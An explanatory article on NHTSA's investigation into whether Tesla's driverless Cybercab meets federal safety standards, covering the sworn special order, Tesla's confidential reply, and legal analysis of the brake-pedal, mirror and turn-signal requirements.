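# Tesla's answer to US regulators on whether the Cybercab meets federal safety standards, and what followed

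## The Cybercab and how the United States certifies cars

The Cybercab is a two-seat electric car that Tesla builds to carry passengers without a human driver. It has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla declared that the car meets every applicable federal safety standard, and began selling rides in it in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026. The same day, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes and enforces those standards, opened an investigation into the declaration.

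NHTSA wrote most of its standards for cars with drivers, and some specify equipment that a driver uses. For example, Rivers (2026) pointed out in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that the brake standard requires a foot control for the service brakes. The Cybercab has no visible foot control. Tesla has since explained its reasoning to NHTSA under oath, but it has asked the agency to keep the whole explanation confidential. Anyone outside Tesla and NHTSA therefore has to work from the car, the law and NHTSA's questions.

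### The car

Tesla unveiled the Cybercab in October 2024, according to Digital Journal's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026). Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* describes a cabin with two seats and no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal. The hood does not open. Passengers press a button on the door to get in and can end the trip in a phone app.

Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide*, a manual for police and fire crews, classes the car as "SAE level 4". SAE International, an engineers' society, rates driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 4 the software does all of the driving within set limits, such as a particular area or certain weather. It does not rely on a person to take over, and the Cybercab has no controls that would let a passenger do so.

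Nobody riding in a Cybercab drives it on ordinary trips, but a person can apparently move one that is stranded. If a Cybercab stops in an intersection, Tesla wants the emergency crew to call the company, whose staff will move the car remotely. Gizmodo noticed that the manual also allows people to move a working car with onboard controls in some situations. Within days of the launch, two riders had posted videos of what seem to be those controls, a virtual joystick on a hidden touchscreen panel. Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* reports that neither rider could get it to move the car.

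Tesla tells riders that the car has no steering wheel or pedals, but it tells emergency crews that the car is "not typically equipped" with them. When NHTSA opened its investigation, it similarly said that the vehicles lack "permanently attached" manual controls. Both phrases would still be accurate if someone attached a wheel and pedals temporarily, and NHTSA later asked Tesla whether it had certified the car that way.

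### Self-certification

Congress established the American system in the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), numbered rules most of which cover one kind of equipment or performance. No. 108 covers lighting, No. 111 covers mirrors and the view to the rear, and No. 135 covers passenger car brakes. A new car must meet or exceed the minimum set by every standard that applies to it.

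Next, the manufacturer works out which standards apply to its vehicle and satisfies itself that the vehicle meets them. It can largely choose how to do this, and it does not have to crash-test the car. SEMA, the trade association for makers of aftermarket car parts, tells its members that they need a reasonable basis for a certification, which can come from engineering analysis, physical tests or computer simulations.

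The federal standards contain detailed test procedures, but those procedures govern the tests that NHTSA itself runs. NHTSA (2020) restated in a Federal Register notice its longstanding position that a manufacturer may certify a vehicle even if the vehicle's design makes it impossible to test under those procedures. The Cybercab has no pedals, so an NHTSA technician may be unable to carry out a braking test that calls for a foot on a pedal, but that alone does not make Tesla's certificate improper. NHTSA's position does not help Tesla where a standard requires the pedal itself.

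Once the manufacturer is satisfied that a vehicle complies with the applicable safety standards, section 30115 of the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* requires it to certify this to the distributor or dealer at delivery and fix a permanent label to the vehicle showing the certification. The Cybercab's label is on the "driver's" side door pillar, and Tesla's manual for emergency crews puts "driver's" in quotation marks.

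Sales can then begin without any official first examining the car. In the European Union, by contrast, a national authority must approve a model before the maker may sell it. NHTSA has explained the difference many times. In reply to a question about seat covers, for example, it said that it does not approve or certify vehicles or equipment, but periodically tests some of them for compliance. NHTSA also says, in a description of its compliance office, that it does not issue approval stickers or certificates. That office has run a testing program since 1968.

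NHTSA checks only some vehicles, and only after certification. Each year it buys and tests a limited number of models. It can also investigate a particular certification, but Condon (2026) reported in *Federal regulators are investigating Musk's new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch* that a new model, even one as unusual as the Cybercab, does not automatically trigger such an audit. The manufacturer can keep the analyses and test results behind a certification in its files until NHTSA asks for them.

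Two legal provisions limit what a manufacturer may declare, and NHTSA cited both in its *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026), the sworn questionnaire it sent a week after the launch. Section 30112 bars anyone from making a vehicle for sale, or selling it, unless the vehicle complies with all applicable standards and a certificate covers it. Certifying a car that fails a standard therefore does not make it legal to sell. Section 30115 bars anyone from issuing a certificate if, exercising reasonable care, they have reason to know that it is "false or misleading in a material respect".

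A company that sincerely believed its car complied would still break that second rule if ordinary care would have given it reason to know otherwise. But a manufacturer that is wrong about a standard doesn't break the rule if a careful company could have made the same error. This matters for the Cybercab because the disagreement is partly about what the law means. NHTSA might conclude that a standard applies to the car and that the car fails it, and still have trouble showing that Tesla had reason to know its certificate was false, particularly if no court or regulator had settled the point beforehand.

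Both provisions also use the word "applicable", so a manufacturer certifies only to the standards that apply to its vehicle, and it makes the initial judgment about which ones do. Tesla may have concluded that some standards written for human drivers do not apply to a car without one. NHTSA singled out this possibility from the start.

### The launch and the investigation

On Thursday, September 3, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, held a launch event for invited guests in Austin and sent dozens of Cybercabs onto the city's streets. Tesla had already run a robotaxi service there for more than a year and had begun offering rides in five other cities in Texas and Florida. Condon reported that, until that day, the company had used only conventional Tesla vehicles, with the usual controls.

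Tesla told NHTSA that it had certified that the Cybercabs meet all applicable standards, and that it planned to add vehicles and locations gradually. This probably didn't surprise the agency. Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, had said on the company's most recent earnings call that Tesla had been open with NHTSA about its plans for years and had "a great relationship" with the agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison. Moravy did not go as far as saying that the two were "in lockstep", according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken*.

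NHTSA opened its investigation on the day of the launch and announced it on Friday, September 4. The investigation is an audit query (AQ26002), which is an inquiry into how a manufacturer met its legal duties. The opening document, NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), is one page long and gives "public information" as the prompt for the inquiry. The investigation covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, far more than the dozens Musk had sent out to carry passengers on launch day.

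NHTSA wrote that it would examine "the process and technical data on which Tesla relied" in certifying the car, along with related issues. The examination would include how far the certification depended on a decision that certain standards do not apply to the Cybercab. Tesla might be able to fix weak test data, which would be a failure of engineering or record-keeping, by running better tests, but testing would not fix a legal mistake about which standards apply.

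A Cybercab could drive flawlessly and still fail a federal standard because it lacks a required mirror. Other federal investigations deal with how well the software drives, and Condon listed several that Tesla already faced. One concerned crashes in fog, glare and other poor visibility, including one in which a pedestrian died. Another covered dozens of cases in which a Tesla, with software doing part of the driving, ran a red light or traveled on the wrong side of the street.

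In NHTSA's announcement, Morrison said that the agency fully supports the safe development and deployment of automated vehicles, but that as the federal regulator "we need to ensure that all of our laws are followed". NHTSA added that over the previous year it had begun work on eight new rules, including changes to the standards on brake pedals, windshield wipers, lighting and rearview mirrors. It said it hoped to finish them in the coming months, and the existing standards stay in force until then.

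Axios called the situation a game of chicken. Tesla was betting either that its reading of the current rules would survive scrutiny or that Washington would change the rules before the disagreement had consequences. The other legal route is an exemption from NHTSA, which lets a company build a limited number of vehicles that do not meet a named standard, but Musk wants to build millions of Cybercabs. Investors seem to have noticed the risk, as Tesla's shares fell nearly 6% on the Friday and gave up the previous day's gains.

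NHTSA says it investigates when certified vehicles appear not to meet the requirements, so the audit query, unlike the agency's routine yearly testing, began with a doubt about the Cybercab's compliance. That doubt arose within hours of the first ride. But opening an investigation is not a finding that Tesla broke the law, and as of September 4 NHTSA had not named a standard that the Cybercab failed or ordered a recall.

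### Timeline, September to December 2026

- September 3: Tesla begins commercial Cybercab service in Austin. NHTSA opens AQ26002.
- September 4: NHTSA announces the investigation.
- September 10: NHTSA sends Tesla a special order, a binding demand for written answers under oath. It contains 21 requests and sets a deadline of September 30. The order became public knowledge on September 15 through Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*.
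- September 23: NHTSA receives a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, the Cybercab among them, exceed posted speed limits in active school zones.
- September 30: The original deadline for the special order. Tesla had asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA moved the date to October 30.
- October 9: NHTSA opens a review of the school-zone petition, separate from AQ26002, to decide whether to grant or deny it. The file is NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026).
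- October 23: With a week left before the new deadline, Tesla is still aiming for first deliveries to customers by the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026).
- October 30: The extended deadline. Tesla answers the order.
- November 6: Rivers reports that the public copy of Tesla's answer consists of one sentence, which declares the entire file confidential business information.
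- November 13: Tesla opens orders to selected customers at $29,990, as reported that day by Klender (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries*.
- December: The month in which Tesla plans to begin deliveries, starting in Austin, according to Potter, in *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory*.

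## What NHTSA asked and what Tesla answered

Tesla gave NHTSA no substantive answer on September 30, the special order's original deadline. Tesla had asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA extended the deadline to October 30. Tesla then replied, but the copy in NHTSA's public investigation file contains only one sentence, which Rivers quoted: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information."

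Eight weeks would have moved the deadline to November 25, twelve days after Tesla opened orders for the car. NHTSA allowed 30 days, which Rivers called splitting the difference. EconoTimes reported the same two dates but gave no reason for the change.

It is a little odd that Tesla needed the time, since it certified the car before the launch and should have had most of the explanation in its files on September 3. But NHTSA had also demanded a search for evidence against the certification, and an officer who must swear that the search was diligent has good reason not to rush it.

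Tesla had asked for extra time in other investigations that year, and got all of it. In March it asked for six more weeks to answer two questions in an investigation involving FSD (Supervised), its driver-assistance software, because of the volume of data. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) shows that the agency agreed the same day. In August Tesla asked for six more weeks to answer a question in another investigation, and NHTSA (2026) agreed a day later. In the Cybercab case Tesla got a little more than half of the time it asked for. The agency appears to have been in more of a hurry this time, though the comparison is loose because the earlier extensions covered particular questions and this one seems to have covered the whole reply.

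### Sworn answers instead of an ordinary request

NHTSA usually gathers information for an audit query by sending the manufacturer an information request letter. In one such letter, sent to Tesla during the FSD investigation, NHTSA said its staff needed the information to evaluate an alleged defect and told the company to hand over documents "whether verified by Tesla or not".

The special order differed from NHTSA's ordinary letters in requiring Tesla to answer under oath. Both rest on section 30166 of title 49 of the US Code, and a company that ignores either can face civil penalties, so Lambert's description of the order as an escalation from a request to a legal demand somewhat overstates the difference. Section 30166 lets the Secretary of Transportation order a company to answer specific questions under oath, and the Secretary has delegated that power to NHTSA's chief counsel.

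Peter Simshauser, NHTSA's chief counsel, signed the order of September 10. He addressed it to Tesla's head of litigation and its associate general counsel for regulatory matters, and told them to send the answers to his office. The correspondence was between lawyers from the start, which fits a dispute that is as much about what the standards mean as about the car's engineering.

NHTSA required an affidavit from "a responsible Tesla officer". The officer had to swear that he or she had directed an inquiry designed to make the answers complete and correct, that Tesla had searched its documents diligently and produced what was relevant, and that the answers responded fully to the order. Civil penalties can follow if Tesla fails to answer fully or truthfully, and criminal ones if it falsifies or withholds information.

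An oath like this is more useful for questions of fact than of law. Tesla's answer would be false if it swore that it had run a brake test and it had not, but if it swore that it had judged the brake standard inapplicable and a court later disagreed, it would still have reported its opinion truthfully. Even then, the oath has some value to NHTSA because it commits Tesla to an account of why it certified the car, which Tesla would struggle to replace with a better one later.

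### The 21 requests

NHTSA first asked about the fleet. Tesla had to state how many Cybercabs there were and what level of automation they had, supply a photograph of the certification label, and list every place where the cars carried paying passengers or where it expected them to. For each place, it had to describe the conditions under which the software may drive, such as maximum speed, road types or hours of the day. In Request 2, NHTSA asked about Tesla's plans to expand beyond those places. NHTSA could use this information to judge how many cars a noncompliance would affect and how quickly that number might grow, but not whether a Cybercab meets a standard.

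**The basis for the certification.** In request 3, NHTSA told Tesla to list each standard that applies to the Cybercab and to which Tesla had certified the car. In request 10, it told Tesla to list every passenger-car standard, or part of one, that Tesla contends does not apply to the Cybercab. Together, the two lists should cover every passenger-car standard, so if one were missing from both, Tesla would seem to have overlooked it.

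Tesla had to justify both lists. In request 4, NHTSA asked how Tesla had decided which standards applied. In request 8, it required Tesla to explain how it had determined that the car complied with each standard on the first list, including whether it had used engineering analysis, physical tests, simulations or something else. Where a standard offers more than one way to comply, Tesla had to identify the one it had chosen.

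For each standard it considered inapplicable, Tesla had to explain the entire basis of its view. NHTSA suggested one possible argument, that a standard was developed for human drivers and "did not when promulgated contemplate" vehicles that do all of the driving themselves. NHTSA also asked, standard by standard, whether Tesla's certification depended on that view. For example, if Tesla thought the rearview camera rules did not apply to the Cybercab but had fitted a camera that met them, the car would comply with that standard even if Tesla lost the legal argument.

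In Request 9, NHTSA asked for any information indicating that the cars do not comply with an applicable standard, including results that Tesla had classified as "non-tests" or as otherwise invalid. This may be the most uncomfortable request for Tesla, because the law forbids a company to issue a certificate that it has reason to know is false. A failed test in Tesla's files from before September 3 would be evidence that it had such reason. The absence of a failed test wouldn't prove that the car complies, but it would make a knowing violation harder to show.

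**Temporary controls.** In requests 5 to 7, NHTSA asked whether a person can drive a Cybercab using temporarily attached controls, and whether Tesla had relied on such controls to certify it. If it had, Tesla had to name the standards concerned and explain how removing the controls is consistent with the make-inoperative prohibition, which bans disabling equipment installed to meet a safety standard. CarScoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* described the suspicion behind these requests, that equipment used to establish compliance might be missing when the car carries passengers. It also noted that the order does not establish that Tesla did this.

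NHTSA then asked about individual parts of the car that a driver would use, naming the relevant standard each time and often the paragraph within it.

| Standard | Subject | What NHTSA wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| No. 101 | Controls, warning lights and gauges | Whether the car has those that the standard requires, and how |
| No. 102 | Gear selection | Whether the car displays its shift position, and how |
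| No. 108 | Turn signals | Whether the signal cancels when a steering wheel turns, and whether it has a manual control; if not, how Tesla found the car compliant |
| No. 111 | Mirrors and rear view | Whether Tesla judged any of the passenger-car requirements inapplicable, and why; whether the car has an inside mirror, an outside mirror and a rearview image, with drawings of each |
| No. 135 | Brakes | How the car satisfies the requirement for a foot control |

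Some of these questions have obvious answers for the car as passengers use it. For example, a car with no steering wheel cannot have a turn signal that cancels when the wheel turns. But for the first four standards in the table, NHTSA also required Tesla to explain how any of its answers would differ with temporary controls installed. In effect, it asked Tesla to describe the car both as it carries passengers and in the form Tesla may have had in mind when it certified the vehicle. If the two differ, Tesla has to say which one its certificate describes.

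NHTSA went further on the brakes. In request 19, according to CarScoops, it quoted the requirement in No. 135 that a foot control activate the service brakes, and reminded Tesla that a manufacturer cannot certify compliance with that provision without a foot-operated brake. This is close to a statement of the agency's position, and it leaves Tesla few possible answers. Tesla could argue that the provision doesn't apply to the Cybercab, or that a temporary pedal satisfied it. Rivers also raised the possibility that the car has a hidden foot control, though this seems unlikely because Tesla describes the car as having no brake pedal.

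NHTSA also asked Tesla to explain how the cars comply without an exemption, which Tesla had not sought. Tesla did not need one if its reading of the rules is right. But if the brake standard applies and NHTSA is reading it correctly, Tesla needed an exemption to lawfully sell a car without a brake pedal.

NHTSA also asked whether any control on the touchscreen lets a passenger move the car, according to a Reuters report relayed in Chinese by 凤凰网科技 (*无方向盘无踏板，美监管机构要求特斯拉限期解释Cybercab认证问题*, 2026). If the virtual joystick that riders seem to have found there works, Tesla could cite it as a kind of control, but it might also weaken a claim that the Cybercab has no human driver for the standards to protect.

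Lambert concluded from the order that NHTSA suspects Tesla's certification "can't be defended". Request 19 somewhat supports that reading, at least for the brakes. But most of the other requests are worded neutrally, and an agency would have to ask them whatever it believed. As of October 23, NHTSA had announced no finding that the Cybercab violates a standard, according to EconoTimes.

### The confidential reply

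The public copy of Tesla's reply does not name the officer who swore to it or the standards that Tesla considers inapplicable. It also does not show how long the reply is or whether Tesla answered every request, so the public cannot judge how candid it was.

Manufacturers often ask NHTSA to keep whole documents confidential. In January, NHTSA (2026) noted in the file of another audit query, AQ25002, that a manufacturer had claimed confidentiality for the entirety of each remaining document responsive to one question. NHTSA (2026) filed a nearly identical note in a further investigation in March. Both notes concern the "remaining" documents under a single question, however, which suggests that the manufacturers had allowed others to be made public. Tesla's claim appears to cover its whole reply, including its written answers. Two notes are a small sample, and other companies may well have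 made claims as broad as Tesla's.

The sentence in the file is only a claim of confidentiality until NHTSA rules on it, though it is worded as fact. Under Part 512 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a company that wants secrecy must send NHTSA's chief counsel the complete material, with the confidential parts marked, and a second copy with those parts removed. It must also describe the information, justify the claim and say how long the protection should last.

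These come with a certificate in which a company official states, under penalty of perjury, that to the best of their knowledge the information has never been available outside the company, apart from any exceptions the certificate lists. So Tesla should have sent NHTSA two signed assurances in October, that its answers were complete and that they were secret.

The chief counsel then decides, using a test from the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records. The act's fourth exemption protects trade secrets and "commercial or financial information" that a company has given the government and that is "privileged or confidential". For decades, courts generally held that information a company had to submit was confidential only if releasing it would probably cause substantial competitive harm, or would make it harder for the government to get such information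 in future.

The Supreme Court rejected the requirement of competitive harm in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual stores took in from food stamps. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given some assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

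That decision makes Tesla's task easier, because it no longer has to show that a rival could profit from its test results. It probably has to show only that it keeps such results to itself. It is less clear whether Tesla had an assurance of privacy. NHTSA routinely posts manufacturers' replies in its investigation files, except for the parts they claim are confidential, so Tesla can hardly have assumed that everything it sent would stay private.

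NHTSA treats the material as confidential until the chief counsel rules. Deadlines apply if somebody requests it under the Freedom of Information Act; otherwise the regulation leaves the timing to the chief counsel. The single sentence had still not been replaced by the reply when Rivers wrote, a week after Tesla's deadline.

The material could still become public in several ways. The chief counsel could reject all or part of Tesla's confidentiality claim, though Tesla would get notice before any release and could ask for reconsideration. Anyone whose request for the material NHTSA refuses can sue, and a judge would then review the claim afresh. Even if the claim succeeds, protection may expire at the end of the period Tesla asked for, and NHTSA can withdraw it if the facts or the law change.

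Section 30167 of title 49 also lets the government disclose confidential material when it is relevant to a proceeding under the vehicle safety law, or when the Secretary of Transportation decides that disclosure is necessary to carry out the law's purpose of reducing crashes, deaths and injuries. If NHTSA formally accused Tesla of selling noncompliant cars, the agency might have to reveal at least some of Tesla's reasoning to respond to it.

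### How much of it should be secret

Tesla has a good case for keeping some of the reply private. Brake test data, simulation results and drawings would help other companies designing cars without controls. Request 2 would probably have produced a list of the cities Tesla plans to enter next, which would help Waymo and other robotaxi operators. Companies customarily keep this sort of information private, and after *Argus Leader* that is most of what Tesla has to show to protect it.

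A claim that the entire file is confidential is much harder to justify. NHTSA asked for a photograph of the certification label, which is attached to every Cybercab on the streets of Austin. It also asked for the car's level of automation, which Tesla has published in its manual for emergency crews, and whether the car has an outside mirror, which any passerby can check. If Tesla answered these requests, its reply contains facts that were already public, and a company cannot keep such facts confidential. The Freedom of Information Act also requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the protected parts.

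The legal reasoning is the most important part to separate. Tesla could argue that this is also commercially valuable, because if it has found a way to sell cars without pedals and without an exemption, a rival could read the argument and do the same. Publishing the reasoning would also give material to anyone planning to sue.

But the exemption covers commercial information, and an argument about what a federal standard means may not be commercial. In 2023, in a case about companies connected with the supply of an execution drug, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that information must be commercial in itself, and that it isn't enough for its release to have commercial consequences. Tesla's brake data would probably meet that test, but its reading of the word "applicable" probably wouldn't. A lawyer for Tesla might reply that the company developed that reading to bring a product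 to market.

Tesla had to answer NHTSA fully whether or not its answers would stay private. That weakens the argument some people make for secrecy, that companies tell regulators more when they expect discretion. The argument has some merit when a company volunteers information.

Another reason to publish the reasoning is that the standards bind every manufacturer, and NHTSA publishes its letters interpreting them so that everyone can follow the same rules. If NHTSA accepted Tesla's reading and closed the investigation without explanation, other companies would learn that a car without a brake pedal can be legal, but not why, and they could not tell whether the same reasoning covered their own designs. Members of the public who disagreed would not know what reasoning to challenge.

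NHTSA could avoid this without releasing Tesla's engineering. It asked for the legal arguments mainly in requests 4, 7 and 10, and for the methods and results behind the certification in request 8. If Tesla followed that numbering, its legal arguments are already largely separate from its engineering.

### What outsiders know of Tesla's position

Apart from the certification, Tesla has publicly offered little more than its conclusion that the Cybercab complies. In September, Axios described the company's argument: the car already meets the standards and therefore needs no exemption. Outlook Business' *US regulator NHTSA has opened an investigation into about 1,000 Tesla Cybercab*, citing Reuters, reported that Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, had said the annual limit of 2,500 exempt vehicles would not apply. None of this explains how a car without a foot brake meets a standard that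 calls for one. Tesla had not commented on the special order by the time 凤凰网科技 wrote about it.

Journalists have offered several explanations. A month before the launch, Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) attributed Tesla's confidence to the Trump administration's plans to drop outdated rules. Those plans may explain why Tesla took the risk, but they cannot be the legal basis for the certificate, because Tesla certified its cars while the existing standards were still in force.

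According to 凤凰网科技, Tesla and other robotaxi companies, including Waymo, support the changes, which would remove the need for steering wheels, brake pedals and mirrors in such cars. I think it would be unfair to treat Tesla's support as an admission that the present rules require this equipment, because a company may simply prefer a clear rule to a dispute with its regulator.

 Wanting a clearer rule is compatible with believing that one already complies.

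Lambert expects Tesla to rely mainly on the argument in request 10, that standards written for human drivers do not apply to a car without one. Tesla has not made this argument in public, so Lambert is inferring it from NHTSA's question. Moravy has said that Tesla discussed its plans with the agency for years, so the staff who drafted the order may already have heard some version of the argument. Those discussions may also explain the requests about temporary controls, which are oddly specific for a car that Tesla advertises as having none.

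Tesla could also have used both arguments, because NHTSA required a separate answer for each standard. It might have argued, for instance, that the mirror requirements do not apply to the Cybercab and that a removable pedal satisfied the brake standard. Only Tesla and NHTSA know whether it did, and what evidence against compliance, if any, Tesla gave NHTSA under request 9.

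## Whether a standard written for drivers applies to a car without one

In request 10, NHTSA invited Tesla to say whether it thought some standards did not bind the Cybercab because they were developed for human drivers. The full argument would go roughly like this:

1. A car has to meet only the standards that apply to it.
2. Some requirements assume that a person drives the car, using particular controls.
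3. Nobody drives a Cybercab, and it lacks those controls.
4. Those requirements therefore do not apply to the Cybercab, and Tesla could lawfully certify it without meeting them.

Tesla has not made this argument in public. Its statement to NHTSA that the car meets all applicable standards is consistent with the argument, but "applicable" is the word in the statute, and a maker of ordinary cars would also use it. Axios came closer to attributing the argument to Tesla, describing the company's position as essentially the one that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, took when it certified a car without manual controls in 2022.

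The law limits a manufacturer's duty to applicable standards, and Cybercabs carry passengers without a human driver. But the argument is weak where it infers that a requirement that assumes a driver doesn't apply to a car without one. A building code that requires a light switch beside every door assumes that the occupants can see, but it still applies to someone building a house for a blind owner, unless the code includes an exception or makes the duty depend on who lives there.

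The statute also makes NHTSA responsible for deciding whether a standard suits a type of vehicle. The agency has to consider this when it issues the standard, as NHTSA's *Removing Regulatory Barriers for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2019) explains. A manufacturer may be right that a passenger-car standard makes no sense for its own passenger car, but it can't excuse itself from the standard without a basis in the wording.

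### Google's question

Google made much of this argument to NHTSA in November 2015. It was developing a car that software alone would drive, with no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal, and it wanted to know how to certify it.

Federal regulations define a driver as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system", and nobody in Google's car would fit that description. Google suggested that NHTSA could treat "driver" as meaningless for such a car, so that any requirement mentioning a driver would not apply. It also suggested that NHTSA could instead treat the software as the driver, or treat the left front seat as the driver's position even if the person sitting there had no control over the car.

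NHTSA (2016) replied in February that it would treat the software as the driver. The agency reasoned that if no occupant can drive the car, it makes more sense to identify the driver as "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving".

Treating Google's software as the driver kept the requirements in force, because the manufacturer then has to establish that the software receives the information a driver must be shown. If a car has no driver, the duty to show the driver something may lapse.

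NHTSA then turned down many of Google's requests. Some would have required changing "the clear language of a provision", which an interpretation may not do. For others, the agency had no way to check that the software complied, and it said it needed one before it could interpret a standard as allowing certification.

The argument about checking compliance looks weaker now, and Tesla could fairly cite NHTSA's 2020 notice on vehicles that the agency cannot test. But the notice would not help Tesla if the standard's wording were clearly against it.

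NHTSA limited the letter to the facts Google had described and said it could revoke its interpretations if new facts emerged, so the letter does not settle anything about the Cybercab. It is still relevant because Google had designed a car that no occupant could drive, and Tesla presents the Cybercab the same way.

### The foot brake

Federal safety standards do not expressly require every control that the Cybercab lacks. NHTSA told Google that no standard expressly requires a steering wheel. Cannon (2026), in *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*, reported that the agency had confirmed that none requires an accelerator pedal either.

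The brake pedal is different because paragraph S5.3.1 of standard No. 135 provides that the service brakes, which slow the car in ordinary driving, "shall be activated by means of a foot control". The parking brake needs a separate control that works by hand or foot.

These words contain no condition and do not mention a driver, so whether they apply to the Cybercab does not depend on whether it has a driver, or on whether that driver is a person or a computer. NHTSA can write conditions when it wants to. In No. 226, for example, it requires a readiness indicator only in vehicles that have a particular kind of protection against ejection in a rollover.

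Google asked NHTSA to declare the foot-control requirement inapplicable, arguing that software would do all the braking. NHTSA agreed that the software could count as the driver and did not dispute Google's claim that the software could stop the car as well as the standard requires. It still concluded that the car "would not comply with S5.3.1 as written". The agency said it would have to amend the standard, and that Google could ask for an exemption in the meantime.

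NHTSA took the same view in its 2019 notice, in which it asked for ideas on amending the standards for cars without manual controls. It sorted the obstacles into three kinds: standards that require a manual control, standards that only use one in a test, and standards containing terms, such as "driver", that become unclear when nobody is driving. No. 135 was its example of a standard that directly requires a control. Request 19 of the special order repeats that position.

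Tesla's best reply is probably that the purpose of a foot brake is to help a human driver. NHTSA explained in 2019 that a foot brake lets a driver slow down while keeping the best possible control of the steering, and that a driver always knows where to find it. A person can also push harder with a foot than with a hand, which matters in a car without power brakes. None of these reasons applies to a computer that sends the brakes an electronic signal.

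General Motors made a broader version of this argument in 2018, when it asked for an exemption. It said that a car without manual controls needs the features that protect its occupants, such as air bags, but not those that a human driver operates or reads.

A standard's purpose helps most in interpreting it when the words have more than one plausible meaning, and "foot control" is hard to read in a second way. Tesla might argue that the electronic part that applies the brakes is the modern equivalent of a foot control. NHTSA observed in 2016 that Google's software had neither feet nor hands, which more or less answers that argument.

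A brake pedal might still be useful in a car that software drives. A passenger might want to stop the car if the software failed, and NHTSA suggested that Google reconsider its view that nobody would ever need a pedal. But a passenger might also press the pedal by accident and override the software, a danger mentioned in *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) by Sidley, a law firm that advises companies on these rules. Choosing between these risks is a question of policy, and NHTSA can settle it for every manufacturer by amending the standard after public comment.

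Tesla could go further and argue that it is absurd to require a pedal nobody is supposed to press. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, came close to agreeing in July when he said that for a vehicle designed never to have a human driver, "it doesn't make any sense to require manual controls", according to Carscoops' *The Feds Might Let Robotaxis Skip The Steering Wheel* (2026).

Even if a brake pedal would be pointless in a car without a driver, Tesla could have built the Cybercab with one. Carscoops reported that people had seen Tesla testing Cybercabs with steering wheels and pedals, and that Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, said in 2025 that the company would fit them if necessary. A car with a pedal would have been a different product from the one Elon Musk wanted to sell, but that isn't a reason to interpret the standard as not requiring a pedal.

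Other parts of No. 135 are easier for Tesla. A manufacturer can address brake wear either by warning the driver or by making the linings checkable from outside or underneath the car. NHTSA thought Google could certify the second option without anyone deciding who the driver was. The standard also requires a brake warning light "in clear view of the driver", and Tesla can argue about how that applies to a car without one. But a car that lacks a required foot control is noncompliant even if it meets every other paragraph of the standard.

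As the standard is now worded, the argument that it does not apply probably fails for the brake pedal. NHTSA's earlier statements also matter to whether Tesla had reason to know that its certificate was false. The agency had given its interpretation of S5.3.1 a decade before the Cybercab carried a paying passenger, and had repeated it in the Federal Register. Tesla may think that interpretation is mistaken, and a court could agree, but the company would struggle to show that a careful manufacturer could have overlooked it.

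### Mirrors

Tesla has a stronger argument under Standard No. 111. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 111, Rear Visibility* (2019) requires vehicles to have rearview mirrors, and that duty does not depend on having a driver. However, one paragraph requires that a mirror "shall provide the driver a view" of an area of road that begins 10.7 meters behind the driver's eyes, and the rearview camera must provide its image to "the vehicle operator".

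If the Cybercab has no driver, there are no eyes to measure the view from and nobody to see it. A lawyer could reasonably argue that the requirement is meaningless for such a car. That argument does not work for the brakes, because an inspector can check an empty car for a brake pedal.

In its reply to Google, NHTSA avoided this conclusion by treating the software as the driver, so that the software could receive the required view. But it had no way to judge whether sensors informed the software as well as mirrors inform a person. For instance, the test for the rearview image refers to the position of the driver's eyes, and NHTSA noted that the software has no such position. It declined to call the car compliant and suggested an exemption. It also acknowledged that the mirror paragraph, as written, might be unnecessary for safety in Google's car, although Google had not shown this.

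Tesla could use that answer to argue that nobody drives the Cybercab, so the standard requires no view. Or it could accept that the software is the driver and argue that the car's cameras provide the view. A lawyer can plead both, but the two arguments contradict each other on whether the car has a driver.

The version with cameras also has the problem that a camera isn't a mirror. In October 2019 NHTSA asked the public whether it should permit cameras as an alternative to inside and outside mirrors. It would have had less reason to ask if cameras already met the standard, though its notice wasn't specifically about driverless cars.

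Mirrors are also useful when nobody is driving. NHTSA pointed out in 2019 that people in a parked car check the outside mirrors to see whether it is safe to get out, and taxi passengers often get out beside traffic. So although the wording of the mirror rule favors Tesla more than the wording of the brake rule does, mirrors remain more useful than a brake pedal in a car without a driver. A warning from the car's sensors could do the same job, perhaps better, but the current standard does not include that option.

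### Turn signals

Paragraph S9.1.1 of Standard No. 108 requires a turn signal unit that is "self-canceling by steering wheel rotation" and that a person can also cancel with "a manually operated control". Both requirements are unconditional. The first presupposes a steering wheel, which no standard expressly requires, while the second expressly requires a hand control.

Google partly addressed this by designing its car to cancel the turn signals based on the position of the steering rack, which turns the front wheels and, in a conventional car, is connected to the steering wheel. NHTSA agreed that this appeared to be what it would have intended if cars without steering wheels had been available when it wrote the standard.

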